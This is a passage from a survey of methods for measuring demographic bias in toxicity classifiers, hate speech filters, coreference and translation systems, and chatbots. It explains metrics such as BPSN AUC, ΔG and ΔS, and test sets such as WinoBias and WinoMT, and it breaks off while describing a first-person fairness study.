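These totals are puzzlingly large. Two rates can differ by at most 1, so one model's sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51. The team trained each version ten times, and the published figures may add up all ten runs, but the paper does not explain this. The relative fall of 29 percent is easier to interpret than either total.

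### Scores that need no threshold

A false positive rate also depends on a threshold. Toxicity classifiers usually output a score between 0 and 1, and each website chooses the score above which it removes a comment. Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. The same classifier could have shown a different gap at a different threshold.

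Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) therefore compared the scores themselves in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Three of their five measures use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for random scores. The measures differ in which comments they compare. "Background" means all comments outside the group.

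| Measure | Comments compared | What a poor value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless comments about the group | The classifier confuses the two within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background comments and harmless comments about the group | False alarms about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background comments and toxic comments about the group | Missed abuse of the group |
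| Negative average equality gap | Harmless comments from both | Harmless comments about the group score higher or lower than others |
| Positive average equality gap | Toxic comments from both | Toxic comments about the group score higher or lower than others |

An invented example shows why one AUC is not enough. Suppose two toxic background comments score 0.60 and 0.70, and two harmless ones score 0.10 and 0.20. Among comments about the group, the harmless ones score 0.65 and 0.75 and the toxic ones 0.80 and 0.90. The subgroup AUC is 1, because both toxic comments about the group outscore both harmless ones. The BPSN AUC, which compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about the group, is only 0.25, because one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.70 against 0.65). A threshold of 0.50 would remove both harmless comments about the group. A threshold of 0.78 would keep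 them but also leave both toxic background comments online.

The two average equality gaps can reveal a shift in scores that is too small to put comments in the wrong order. Each is

½ − P

so it is 0 when neither set tends to score higher and +0.5 when every comment about the group scores higher than every background comment. Readers who consult the paper should know that it also defines the gap as an area between curves, and that formula as printed gives the opposite sign. The published results follow the version above.

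Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. On template sentences containing the word "homosexual", the early version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word was more likely than not to score above a toxic sentence without it. The later version, which Jigsaw built with the remedy from the earlier paper, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

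The negative average equality gap for "homosexual" fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Harmless sentences containing the word still scored higher than nearly all other harmless ones, although most no longer scored above toxic ones. The remaining gap would matter little to a website that removed only the highest-scoring comments, but it could matter to one that ranked all its comments by score.

The team then turned to 1.8 million real comments that people had labelled for toxicity, 450,000 of which were also labelled for the identities mentioned. Raters judged 8 percent of all the comments toxic, but 28 percent of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Each AUC compares toxic with harmless comments pair by pair, so these different base rates do not distort it directly. They can distort pinned AUC, an earlier measure by Dixon and colleagues, which its inventors later replaced. The team found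 more bias with the real comments than with the templates. They also found that the later version of Perspective had improved clearly on short comments but much less on comments of all lengths.

Even five measures together can miss a difference between groups. In one simulated case, the scores for one group were more spread out than the background scores, but the scores of toxic and harmless comments did not overlap, and all five measures were close to their ideal values. Threshold-free measures also cannot replace a check at the threshold a website actually uses, because that threshold determines whose comments are removed.

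The Perspective results are now mainly of historical interest. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Once it closes, other researchers will have no public service for repeating many of the published measurements.

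### Newer hate speech filters

Newer classifiers still have the problem that Dixon and colleagues described. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves) and too many posts that argued against hatred. They also missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

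Large language models can also act as filters, and their gaps may look different. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of English test sentences. It used 421 templates that exist in the same form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

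For each hateful template, they recorded a 1 if a model missed the version about a given group and a 0 if it didn't, then subtracted the share of the other six versions that it missed. If a model misses the version about women and one of the other six, the template's result for women is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The average over all the templates is the group's excess false negative rate.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) above 0.95 on the full HateCheck set. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, and the fourth model missed only two sentences about women. Testing only for false alarms, as in the "gay" example, would not have revealed these gaps.

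The models also had to explain their decisions. Hy4 classed "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but classed the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. It missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it said the sentence was personal or didn't target a group, but cited group membership for at least one other version. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but moderators who read them would see different standards applied to otherwise identical sentences.

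Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, changes small enough to be due to chance. The definition does not list immigrants. Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and some of its explanations mentioned that the definition left them out.

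False positives followed a different pattern. On the full HateCheck set, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the set includes for only some groups. On templates shared by all seven groups, the rate for Black people was still 3.6 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from the mix of test sentences, although wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs still silences the people who use them.

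### Comparing many groups

With seven groups or 51 identity terms, a tester has many gaps to summarise. Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed the 146 papers surveyed by Blodgett and colleagues and found that 22 of the 26 suitable measures fit three general forms. To see how the forms differ, suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.95 for five groups and 0.65 for a sixth, and each group has the same number of positive examples.

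| Form | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | How far apart are two groups, on average? | Average difference over all 15 pairs | 0.10 |
| Background comparison | How far is a group from the overall result? | Average difference from the overall TPR of 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Multi-group comparison | Does group membership affect the result at all? | Largest TPR minus smallest | 0.30 |

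A tester who wants to know whether disadvantaged groups get worse results than a privileged group can use the privileged group as the background, instead of the whole test set.

All three results are correct, but it is hard to tell from 0.08 that the classifier misses 35 percent of the sixth group's cases and 5 percent of everyone else's. Adding ten more groups with a TPR of 0.95 would reduce the pairwise average to 0.04 without improving anything for the sixth group. The largest-minus-smallest figure would stay at 0.30, but it doesn't identify the group. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's result whenever possible.

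They tested these measures on three systems built on the 2019 model RoBERTa. Two classified the feeling in a sentence, one as positive or negative and the other as positive, negative or neutral. They wrote templates for these two systems covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability. The largest gaps were for disability and the smallest for nationality. The third system recognised names in text, and they tested it on sentences containing country names, with the countries sorted into six groups by economic output.

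Whether a gap appeared could depend on the choice of score. For sentences that described someone as "cis" (not transgender), the two-way classifier had a prominent gap in false negative rates but none in false positive rates. It missed positive feeling in these sentences more often than in others, but was no more likely to read negative sentences as positive.

Some measures also give misleading results because they are not divided by the number of comparisons. The equality differences of Dixon and colleagues are sums. If every group's rate is 0.02 away from the overall rate, the sum is 0.10 for five groups and 1.00 for fifty. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.02 in both cases. The Disparity Score adds up the differences between pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups. With three groups there are three pairs, so the result is correct, but with eleven groups there are 55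 pairs and the result is five times too large. Dixon and colleagues compared models on the same 51 terms, so the missing division does not undermine their finding that the remedy helped, but their sums cannot be compared with those from a study that used a different number of terms.

Czarnowska and colleagues also prefer differences to ratios. For the two-way sentiment classifier, the ratio of false negative rates for female and male names suggested a gap, but both rates were low, so a tiny difference produced a large ratio. A significance test on the classifier's probabilities for the same names found no evidence of a systematic difference (p = 0.87). When both rates are high, a ratio can make a serious gap look minor.

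Differences can also mislead readers who do not know the underlying rates. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers on posts in African American Vernacular English, so it grouped posts by how people write rather than by whom they mention. The false positive rate of one classifier, SpanEmo, rose from 25 percent on posts with few features of the dialect to 60 percent on posts with many. This was the largest disparity in the study by difference but the smallest by ratio. GPT-4o-mini failed to detect joy four times as often in the dialect as in general American English, but its average miss rate for joy was only 9 percent. If a study publishes both groups' rates, readers can calculate the difference and the ratio and judge which one matters for their use.

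Of the fifteen measures that Czarnowska and colleagues tested, only the two average equality gaps of Borkan and colleagues are signed, meaning that they show the direction of the gap. In the test with country names, these showed that the system gave the names of the richest countries a lower probability of being places. Someone who saw an unsigned gap between rich and poor countries might have assumed the reverse.

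A significance test does not measure the size of a gap. The two-way sentiment classifier had only small gaps between nationalities, yet the test gave p = 0.016, which suggests that the difference is real, not that it is large. Czarnowska and colleagues advise testers to choose a few measures that suit the harm, including one based on the classifier's decisions and one based on its probabilities, and to add a significance test if needed. They also advise reporting every measure chosen, even those that show no gap, because a tester who computed all 22 measures and published only the largest gap could make almost any classifier look biased.

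## Measuring the gap in pronoun resolution and translation

Errors are harder to find in translation than in text classification, because a mistake may be a single word in a long sentence. Most sentences also contain no word that could reveal bias. Researchers have therefore built test sets in which the correct translation of every sentence depends on someone's gender.

The first of these sets tested pronoun resolution, the part of coreference resolution that deals with words like "she". Translation often requires the same step. Spanish has "doctor" for a man and "doctora" for a woman, so anyone translating a sentence into Spanish that mentions a doctor, a nurse and "her" has to work out which of the two "her" refers to.

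### With and against the stereotype

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced WinoBias, the test set used in several of the studies above. It includes this sentence:

> The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books.

"She" refers to the librarian, and so would "he" in its place. In the US labour statistics that the team used, women make up 84 percent of librarians and 41 percent of analysts, so the version with "she" fits the stereotype and the version with "he" goes against it. A system that relies on the stereotype may link "he" to the analyst.

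WinoBias has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Some, like the one above, require knowledge of the world. Others can be resolved by grammar alone, as in the invented example, "The secretary called the physician and thanked him for the advice". Here "him" cannot refer to the secretary, because English would then use "himself". The gap is the difference between a system's F1 on sentences that fit the stereotype and its F1 on sentences that go against it. The table gives F1, as a percentage, for three systems of the time.

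| System | Knowledge needed: fits | Knowledge needed: against | Grammar enough: fits | Grammar enough: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Statistical features | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| Neural network | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

All three systems did worse when the correct answer went against the stereotype, by 21.1 points on average. Even where grammar determined the answer, the neural network had a gap of 13.5 points.

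One cause of the gap was the training text. The two trainable systems learned from OntoNotes, where over 80 percent of the people referred to by gendered pronouns were male. Zhao and colleagues removed the names from this text, added a copy with the genders swapped, and retrained the neural network on both, using word vectors that another team had adjusted to reduce bias. On held-out sentences that required knowledge, the gap fell from 27.2 points to 2.1, while F1 on ordinary text fell by less than one point.

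Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) published a similar set, Winogender, at the same time, in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Its 720 sentences each mention only one occupation and one other person, such as a paramedic and a passenger, and come in versions with "she", "he" and "they". Ten people judged each sentence, and 94.9 percent of their answers matched the intended ones.

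The usual score for Winogender is the share of sentence pairs in which the system's answer changes when "he" becomes "she". It was 68 percent for a rule-based system, 28 percent for a statistical one and 13 percent for a neural one. Like other prediction measures, this score does not depend on whether either answer is right. Both teams warn that their test sets can show that a system is biased, but not that it is unbiased. Winogender also treats different grammatical forms of a pronoun as equivalent, although *WinoPron* (2024) found that systems have more trouble with object forms such as "him".

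### Turning the sentences into a translation test

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, combined the two sets into WinoMT. It has 3,888 English sentences: about 1,820 for each gender and 240 with "they". Suppose the sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her with the procedure", and "her" is the doctor. The test has three steps:

1. The system translates the sentence into a language that marks gender, such as Spanish.
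2. An alignment program matches the English words with the Spanish ones and finds that "the doctor" has become "el doctor".
3. A second program reads the gender from the article or the ending. "El doctor" is masculine, so the translation is wrong.

Adding languages is easy because nobody has to write a correct translation first. The two programs make mistakes, for example with the French article "l'", which is the same for both genders. Native speakers checked 100 translations for each system and language. They agreed with the programs 87 percent of the time on average, and with each other 90 percent of the time.

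Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the occupation has the right gender. Stanovsky and colleagues add two gap scores:

ΔG = F1 for men − F1 for women

ΔS = F1 for sentences that fit the stereotype − F1 for sentences that go against it

Three hypothetical translators show why a tester needs both. The figures are for a test set in which half the sentences are about women, half fit the stereotype, and the two divisions are independent.

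| Translator | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the masculine | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The first translator gets every woman wrong, whether nurse or carpenter, so ΔS is 0. The second gets every female carpenter and every male nurse wrong, so it does equally badly on women and men and ΔG is 0. The coin-tosser has neither gap but is useless, so the gaps mean little without the accuracy.

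The commercial systems of 2019 were mixtures of these types. The table shows some of the results.

| System and target language | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Amazon Translate, Hebrew | 50.5 | 10.3 | 47.3 |
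| SYSTRAN, French | 45.0 | 44.0 | 9.4 |

ΔS was positive for all six systems tested, in every language. Microsoft's German translations had the highest accuracy and no gap between women and men, but they were heavily stereotyped. SYSTRAN's French translations were closer to those of the translator that always chooses the masculine.

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* that accuracy can fall below 50 percent partly because the scoring counts a translation as wrong when the programs find no gender in it. Sentences with "they" also lower the score, because languages such as Italian have no matching neutral form.

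In another experiment, Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's. Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent. The pronoun already indicated the gender, so the adjective would not have helped a system that used the pronoun properly.

### What balance buys

These sets are designed to be balanced. WinoBias includes each sentence twice, once with a male pronoun and once with a female one, so the women's sentences are neither longer nor harder than the men's. That removes the main doubt about the gaps found with occupations and biographies, where the women and men had written different texts. A system also can't raise its score by guessing the more common gender, because both are equally common. Balance matters especially for F1, which shifts when men outnumber women in the test set.

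However, researchers wrote the sentences by hand to fit a few patterns. A system might make errors because of the patterns themselves, or do well on them and fail on other sentences. Testers can check for this by rewording the sentences or replacing them with natural ones.

### Rewording the templates

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) reworded Winogender without changing whom the pronouns refer to. They replaced words with synonyms, added adjectives such as "cruel", or inserted clauses such as "who just returned from the beach". These changes should not affect a measure of gender bias, but they can expose or hide other tendencies that have nothing to do with occupations, such as linking "she" to the nearest person.

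The changes were large enough to alter the ranking of systems. On the original sentences, SpanBERT, a coreference system, looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering system. SpanBERT looked more biased than UnifiedQA when a clause was added after the second person mentioned, or an adjective before the occupation, though these additions barely changed what the sentences meant.

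*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) found similar effects in other language tasks. In one experiment, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion from the originals. Nine changed from a higher score for men to no significant difference, three did the reverse, and one changed from a higher score for men to a higher score for women. Elsewhere, changing a template from active to passive voice moved one gap from −0.114 to 0.175.

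Both studies used models that are now old. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) repeated the check on two current commercial models, but for geographic bias. The models rated places on matters such as residents' intelligence. If a developer had trained a model to pass the published test, the bias should have been weaker with the original wording than with four reworded versions, but it wasn't for either model. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did change with the wording. When the rating scale was reversed, its refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10 percent to 61 percent for places identified by coordinates. A tester who dropped the refusals would be comparing different sets of places across wordings.

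Anyone who uses templates should therefore write several versions of each and report how much the gap varies between them. Selvam and colleagues likewise suggest publishing a measure of uncertainty instead of a single number.

### Sentences from real texts

Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, searched Wikipedia and medical research papers for sentences with an occupation and a pronoun that refers to it. They used 14 grammatical patterns based on the sentences in WinoBias and Winogender. The resulting dataset, BUG, has 108,419 sentences. They average 31 words, compared with 14 in WinoMT, and BUG's vocabulary is nearly sixty times as large as WinoMT's.

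The labels are less reliable than in a handwritten set. People who checked about 1,700 sentences found that 85 percent were labelled correctly. In one mislabelled sentence, a physician respects "her autonomy", meaning the patient's. The search had labelled the physician as a woman, so a reasonable masculine translation would be marked wrong. Levy and colleagues published the checked sentences separately for testers who need better labels.

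They tested three freely available translation systems in eight languages. Both gaps were positive in all 24 combinations, with ΔG between 14.8 and 55.2 points and ΔS between 12.4 and 24.3. Odd sentences alone therefore don't explain the reliance on stereotypes seen in WinoMT. This reliance also grew with the number of pronouns in the sentence, which would have been hard to detect with a set of short templates.

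Accuracy on BUG averaged 69.9 percent, compared with 47.6 percent in the earlier work, and Levy and colleagues attribute the rise to the make-up of the set. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by three to one, and stereotypical sentences outnumber the others by about two to one. A system that always chose the masculine would be right on 76 percent of the sentences, above the average for the systems tested. The team also released a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences.

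For pronoun resolution, the evidence from natural text is weaker. Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes documents, and the neural network's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. They conclude that systems often ignore gender when they have enough other clues. But that F1 covers every link in the documents, and most links have nothing to do with occupations, so bias in a few of them would barely change the score. On the checked BUG sentences, SpanBERT still had a ΔS of 6.0 points and a ΔG of 10.2.

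BUG has natural sentences but no counterfactual pairs. Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) tried to get both in *MT-GenEval*. Professional linguists rewrote English sentences from Wikipedia with the other gender, and translators then translated both versions into eight languages. The test set has 300 pairs. Even trained annotators introduced stereotypes. One changed "nurse" to "male nurse" when writing a man's version, although "nurse" already applies to both men and women.

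To score a translation, the test compares the two human versions and marks the translation wrong if it contains any word that occurs only in the version with the wrong gender. For example, a Spanish translation about a male librarian should contain "bibliotecario", not "bibliotecaria". A pair counts as right only when both translations are right, so a system can't succeed by always choosing one gender. The method can miss an error when the system uses a synonym that neither human translator chose.

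MT-GenEval also includes passages where only an earlier sentence shows the person's gender. In one, a man "wriggles free", and he is "the librarian" in the next sentence. Professional translators judged the output of three commercial systems on 600 such passages, half about women. The systems chose the right gender in 50.5 to 61.3 percent of cases, depending on the system and language, so they made little use of the earlier sentence. WinoMT cannot detect this weakness because all its clues are in the same sentence as the occupation.

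### Why a quality score can miss the error

Developers usually judge a translation system by its overall quality. BLEU, a widely used score, calculates what share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appears in a human reference translation. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference.

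A correct Spanish translation of the sentence about the doctor is "La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento". If a system writes "El doctor" instead of "La doctora" and gets everything else right, 11 of its 13 words match. So do 10 of 12 pairs, 9 of 11 triples and 8 of 10 sequences of four:

BLEU = (11/13 × 10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10)^¼ = 0.82

Suppose another system gets the doctor right but ends the sentence with "la intervención" instead of "el procedimiento". Its translation is correct, but it also differs from the reference in two words, and its BLEU is again 0.82. The score does not distinguish between using a harmless synonym and translating a female doctor as male. Few sentences in a whole test set depend on anyone's gender, so even a system that made every such error might score only slightly lower.

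Newer quality scores can have the same weakness. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) had people read translations of short English texts and count the people mentioned in them. For example, if a text uses "her" twice and both refer to "the architect", the correct count is one. Four language models translated the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and high quality scores were not associated with correct counts.

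A gender test cannot replace a quality test either. WinoMT has no reference translations, so BLEU can't be computed on it, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out. A developer who tuned a system on WinoMT alone could make the rest of each translation worse without noticing. The same paper warns that large negative gaps, which favour women or unstereotypical translations, are as undesirable as positive ones.

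BLEU is more useful when a tester compares it across counterfactual pairs. Currey and colleagues took masculine and feminine versions of the same content and subtracted the feminine BLEU score from the masculine one. Averaged over the eight languages, the three commercial systems scored 9.6 points higher on the masculine versions. There was almost no difference in Arabic, but the gap reached 15.3 points in Russian.

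Wrong endings on gendered words explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. A German speaker examined sentences with especially large differences in either direction and found that most also differed in parts unrelated to gender. One system translated "I wanted my mother back" as saying that the speaker had taken care of her mother. Its translation was closer to the original when the sentence said "father" instead. This pilot study used one reader and sentences selected for their large differences, so it cannot show how common such cases are.

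### Language models as translators

Large language models now do much of the work of older translation systems, and newer models can handle gender better. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tested systems on a German version of WinoMT. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the most accurate in every target language and had the smallest average gap, at 2.4 percent. Google Translate was the weakest overall. In the Slavic languages, only GPT-4o-mini and DeepL chose the right gender more than half the time. Because German itself marks gender, these scores can't be compared with scores for translation from English.

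Manna and colleagues tested how smaller open models translate the original English sentences into Italian. Llama 2 is a general model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained to follow translation instructions. The table also includes mBART, an older type of translation system. All figures are percentages.

| System | Men right | Women right | Fits stereotype | Against stereotype | Both versions right |
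|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 64.8 | 40.1 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 65.2 | 36.6 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 75.9 | 49.7 | 36.7 |
| mBART | 83.2 | 46.5 | 76.6 | 54.0 | 38.5 |

TowerInstruct, which was trained on instructions, had a much smaller accuracy gap between men and women than Llama 2 (20.9 points versus 57.5), partly because it was less accurate for men. Its gap between stereotypical and other sentences was no smaller, at 26.2 points versus Llama 2's 24.7. The older mBART did about as well as the best language model.

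The last column, the strictest measure, gives the percentage of pairs in which the model translated the occupation correctly with both "he" and "she". A translator that always chose the masculine, or always followed the stereotype, would score 0, and one that chose the gender at random would score 25. Llama 2 and TowerBase scored below 25, so many of their correct translations must have come from a habitual choice of gender rather than from the pronoun.

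The failures also differed by gender. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), which introduced this measure, found that translations often lacked a feminine form when "she" referred to someone in a male-dominated job, but it did not find the reverse problem with "he" and female-dominated jobs. Llama 2 and TowerBase similarly never used the Italian feminine for "mechanic". Someone who saw only ΔS might have thought that stereotypes about both genders caused equal difficulty.

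These models have only 7 billion parameters, and even GPT-4o-mini is far behind the strongest models of late 2026. The results show that the stereotype gap persisted after the change from translation systems to language models, but they do not show that the best current models still have it.

### When the sentence does not state the gender

English speakers can say "I am happy" without revealing their gender, but in Italian they have to choose between "contento" and "contenta". Neither choice can be wrong about the gender, so accuracy has no meaning for such sentences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) shows that accuracy on ambiguous sentences appeared to rise in Russian only because the program that identifies gender had labelled masculine forms "neutral". Testers therefore measure which gender a system chooses, a prediction measure in the sense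 used earlier.

Manna and colleagues replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they". When the translated occupation had a detectable gender, it was masculine in about 85 percent of translations by Llama 2 and TowerBase and 75 percent of those by TowerInstruct. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) found the same preference for the masculine in natural sentences from TED talks, translated into Italian by TowerInstruct and mBART. Annotators marked each person in the English text as male, female or ambiguous, then marked the Italian words that reveal a gender. An Italian sentence that doesn't reveal one gets no mark, so the method credits neutral translations instead of counting them as failures.

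The widest recent comparison uses translations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender and uses the same pronoun for women and men. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences. They tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on translation into Spanish, and 14 of them on French as well. All the systems favoured masculine forms, most strongly for "housekeeper", although women hold 96.5 percent of such jobs in the Basque Country. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems translated mostly as feminine.

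Murillo and colleagues compared the translations with official employment figures. For Spanish, the correlation between the share of feminine translations and the share of women in each occupation was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A higher correlation means the translations follow the labour market more closely, which some readers may see as accuracy and others as stereotyping. Either way, the translation is a guess about the person's gender. Spanish and French grammar also default to the masculine, so a masculine form for a housekeeper of unknown gender is less clearly an error than "el doctor" for a woman. By 2018, Google Translate had begun to show users both forms for some sentences, which avoids the guess.

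The team also tested whether translation quality differed between masculine and feminine sentences. They prepared both versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, had the systems translate them into Basque, and compared the output with human references. Most of the differences were small and not statistically significant. Batua did significantly better on the masculine versions when translating from Spanish, by both quality scores. NLLB-200 and Claude Sonnet 4 did significantly better on the feminine versions when translating from English, but only by one of the two scores.

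These differences are at most 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of matching characters and words, compared with 9.6 BLEU points in MT-GenEval. The Basque results do not establish that the earlier quality gap has closed for languages such as German or Russian, because Basque has no gender agreement for a translator to get wrong, while the target languages in MT-GenEval have a great deal of it. The scores and most of the systems also differ.

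## Measuring the gap in dialogue and other open-ended output

A chatbot can suggest a hobby or write a bedtime story in thousands of acceptable ways. No gold label can cover them all, so a tester has to score some property of the replies other than correctness, such as politeness, and compare the scores for women and men.

Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, define fairness for such systems as

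E[M(D(C_A))] = E[M(D(C_B))]

where C_A is a message that refers to group A, C_B is the same message altered to refer to group B, and D is the dialogue system that replies. M turns each reply into a number, and E is the average over many messages. A system can be fair by one choice of M and unfair by another, so the choice needs a reason.

### What can stand in for a right answer

The table lists common substitutes for a gold label.

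| Substitute | What testers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Share of replies that a classifier flags as offensive | The classifier may have gaps of its own |
| Sentiment | Whether a program rates the reply as positive or negative | A negative reply may be appropriate |
| Diversity | Number of different words and word pairs, relative to the length of the replies | Varied replies can still be wrong |
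| Associated words | How often replies mention careers or family | The topic may call for these words |
| Refusals | Share of requests that the system declines | Some requests deserve a refusal |
| Ratings by people | Readers' judgements of the replies | Readers disagree and may lack expertise |
| Ratings by a model | Another model's judgements of the replies | The model may react to differences that people don't notice |

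Politeness classifiers have the same problem that Dixon and colleagues found in toxicity filters. They may rate a chatbot's kind replies to gay users as rude because the replies repeat the word "gay". Similarly, sentiment classifiers may rate "I'm so sorry for your loss" as negative because of the words "sorry" and "loss", even though it is a good reply to a bereaved person.

Refusals are easier to measure than answer quality, but a chatbot that refuses nobody can still give some groups worse answers. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) cites an earlier test of career advice in which the models refused nobody, but their replies differed between groups in sentiment, formality and hedging (the use of words such as "perhaps"). Refusals can also distort the other scores. If a chatbot refuses to answer one group's hardest questions, its average quality for that group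 may rise because only the easier questions remain.

### Pairs of messages that differ in a word

Liu and colleagues tested two chatbots they had trained on about 2.5 million exchanges from Twitter. One composed its replies word by word, and the other picked them from 500,000 stored messages. The team collected other tweets containing words such as "he" or "dad" and made a second version of each with "she" or "mom". For race, they replaced standard English with African American English, for example "this" with "dis". Each test used 300,000 pairs.

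In one pair, the message praised someone's cute laugh. The second chatbot replied that he was "the sweetest" when the message used "he", and that she was cute but "kinda evil" when it used "she". The table gives the overall results for gender.

| Measure | Composed replies, male words | Composed replies, female words | Stored replies, male words | Stored replies, female words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
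| Offensive replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Strongly positive replies | 2.62% | 2.53% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| Strongly negative replies | 0.71% | 1.15% | 1.86% | 1.96% |
| Diversity score | 0.193% | 0.190% | 3.18% | 2.42% |
| Family words per 100 replies | 2.2 | 3.5 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Career words per 100 replies | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Messages with female words drew more offensive replies from both chatbots, and so did messages with African American English. For the chatbot with stored replies, the offence rate rose from 12.4 to 16.4 percent.

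With 300,000 pairs, even a gap of 0.09 percentage points in the share of composed replies that were strongly positive (9 in 10,000) was significant (p = 0.028). The difference in career words for the same chatbot was not significant (p = 0.21), and the team did not test the difference in diversity for significance.

The gender test by Liu and colleagues mostly measures how the chatbots respond to messages about women, because changing "he" to "she" in a tweet about someone's laugh changes who the tweet is about, not who wrote it. The test therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the chatbots talk to women in a less friendly way. The dialect test comes closer to measuring how the chatbots treat the writer, although swapping a few words doesn't reproduce how people who speak African American English write. Some of the gap in offensive replies could also come from the classifier that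 flagged them, if it reacts to words such as "she".

The team then retrained the first chatbot with a penalty that pulled together the vectors for paired words such as "he" and "she". This closed the gap, but 22.98 percent of replies were still offensive for both genders. A tester who reported only the gap would call this chatbot fair and leave out how often its replies were offensive. Liu and colleagues also warn that this method may make replies less diverse.

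### The same request under different names

A tester could check whether a chatbot treats women and men equally by collecting real conversations and comparing the average ratings for each group. The averages would mislead if the two groups asked about different things. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of coding questions and 60 percent of legal questions well, whoever asks them. If men's questions are 80 percent coding and 20 percent law, and women's are the reverse, men get good answers 84 percent of the time and women 66 percent.

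The women in this example get worse answers on average, and the company might want to improve its legal advice for that reason. But the chatbot isn't responding to their gender, so changing how it handles users' names would not help. A tester can check whether a gap comes from users' gender or from the questions they ask by using counterfactual pairs, in which the same question is sent once under a woman's name and once under a man's name.

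Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used this method at OpenAI. "First-person" refers to fairness towards the user, as opposed to someone the system is judging, such as a job applicant. ChatGPT can store a user's name from earlier chats, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15 percent of chats. The test had four steps:

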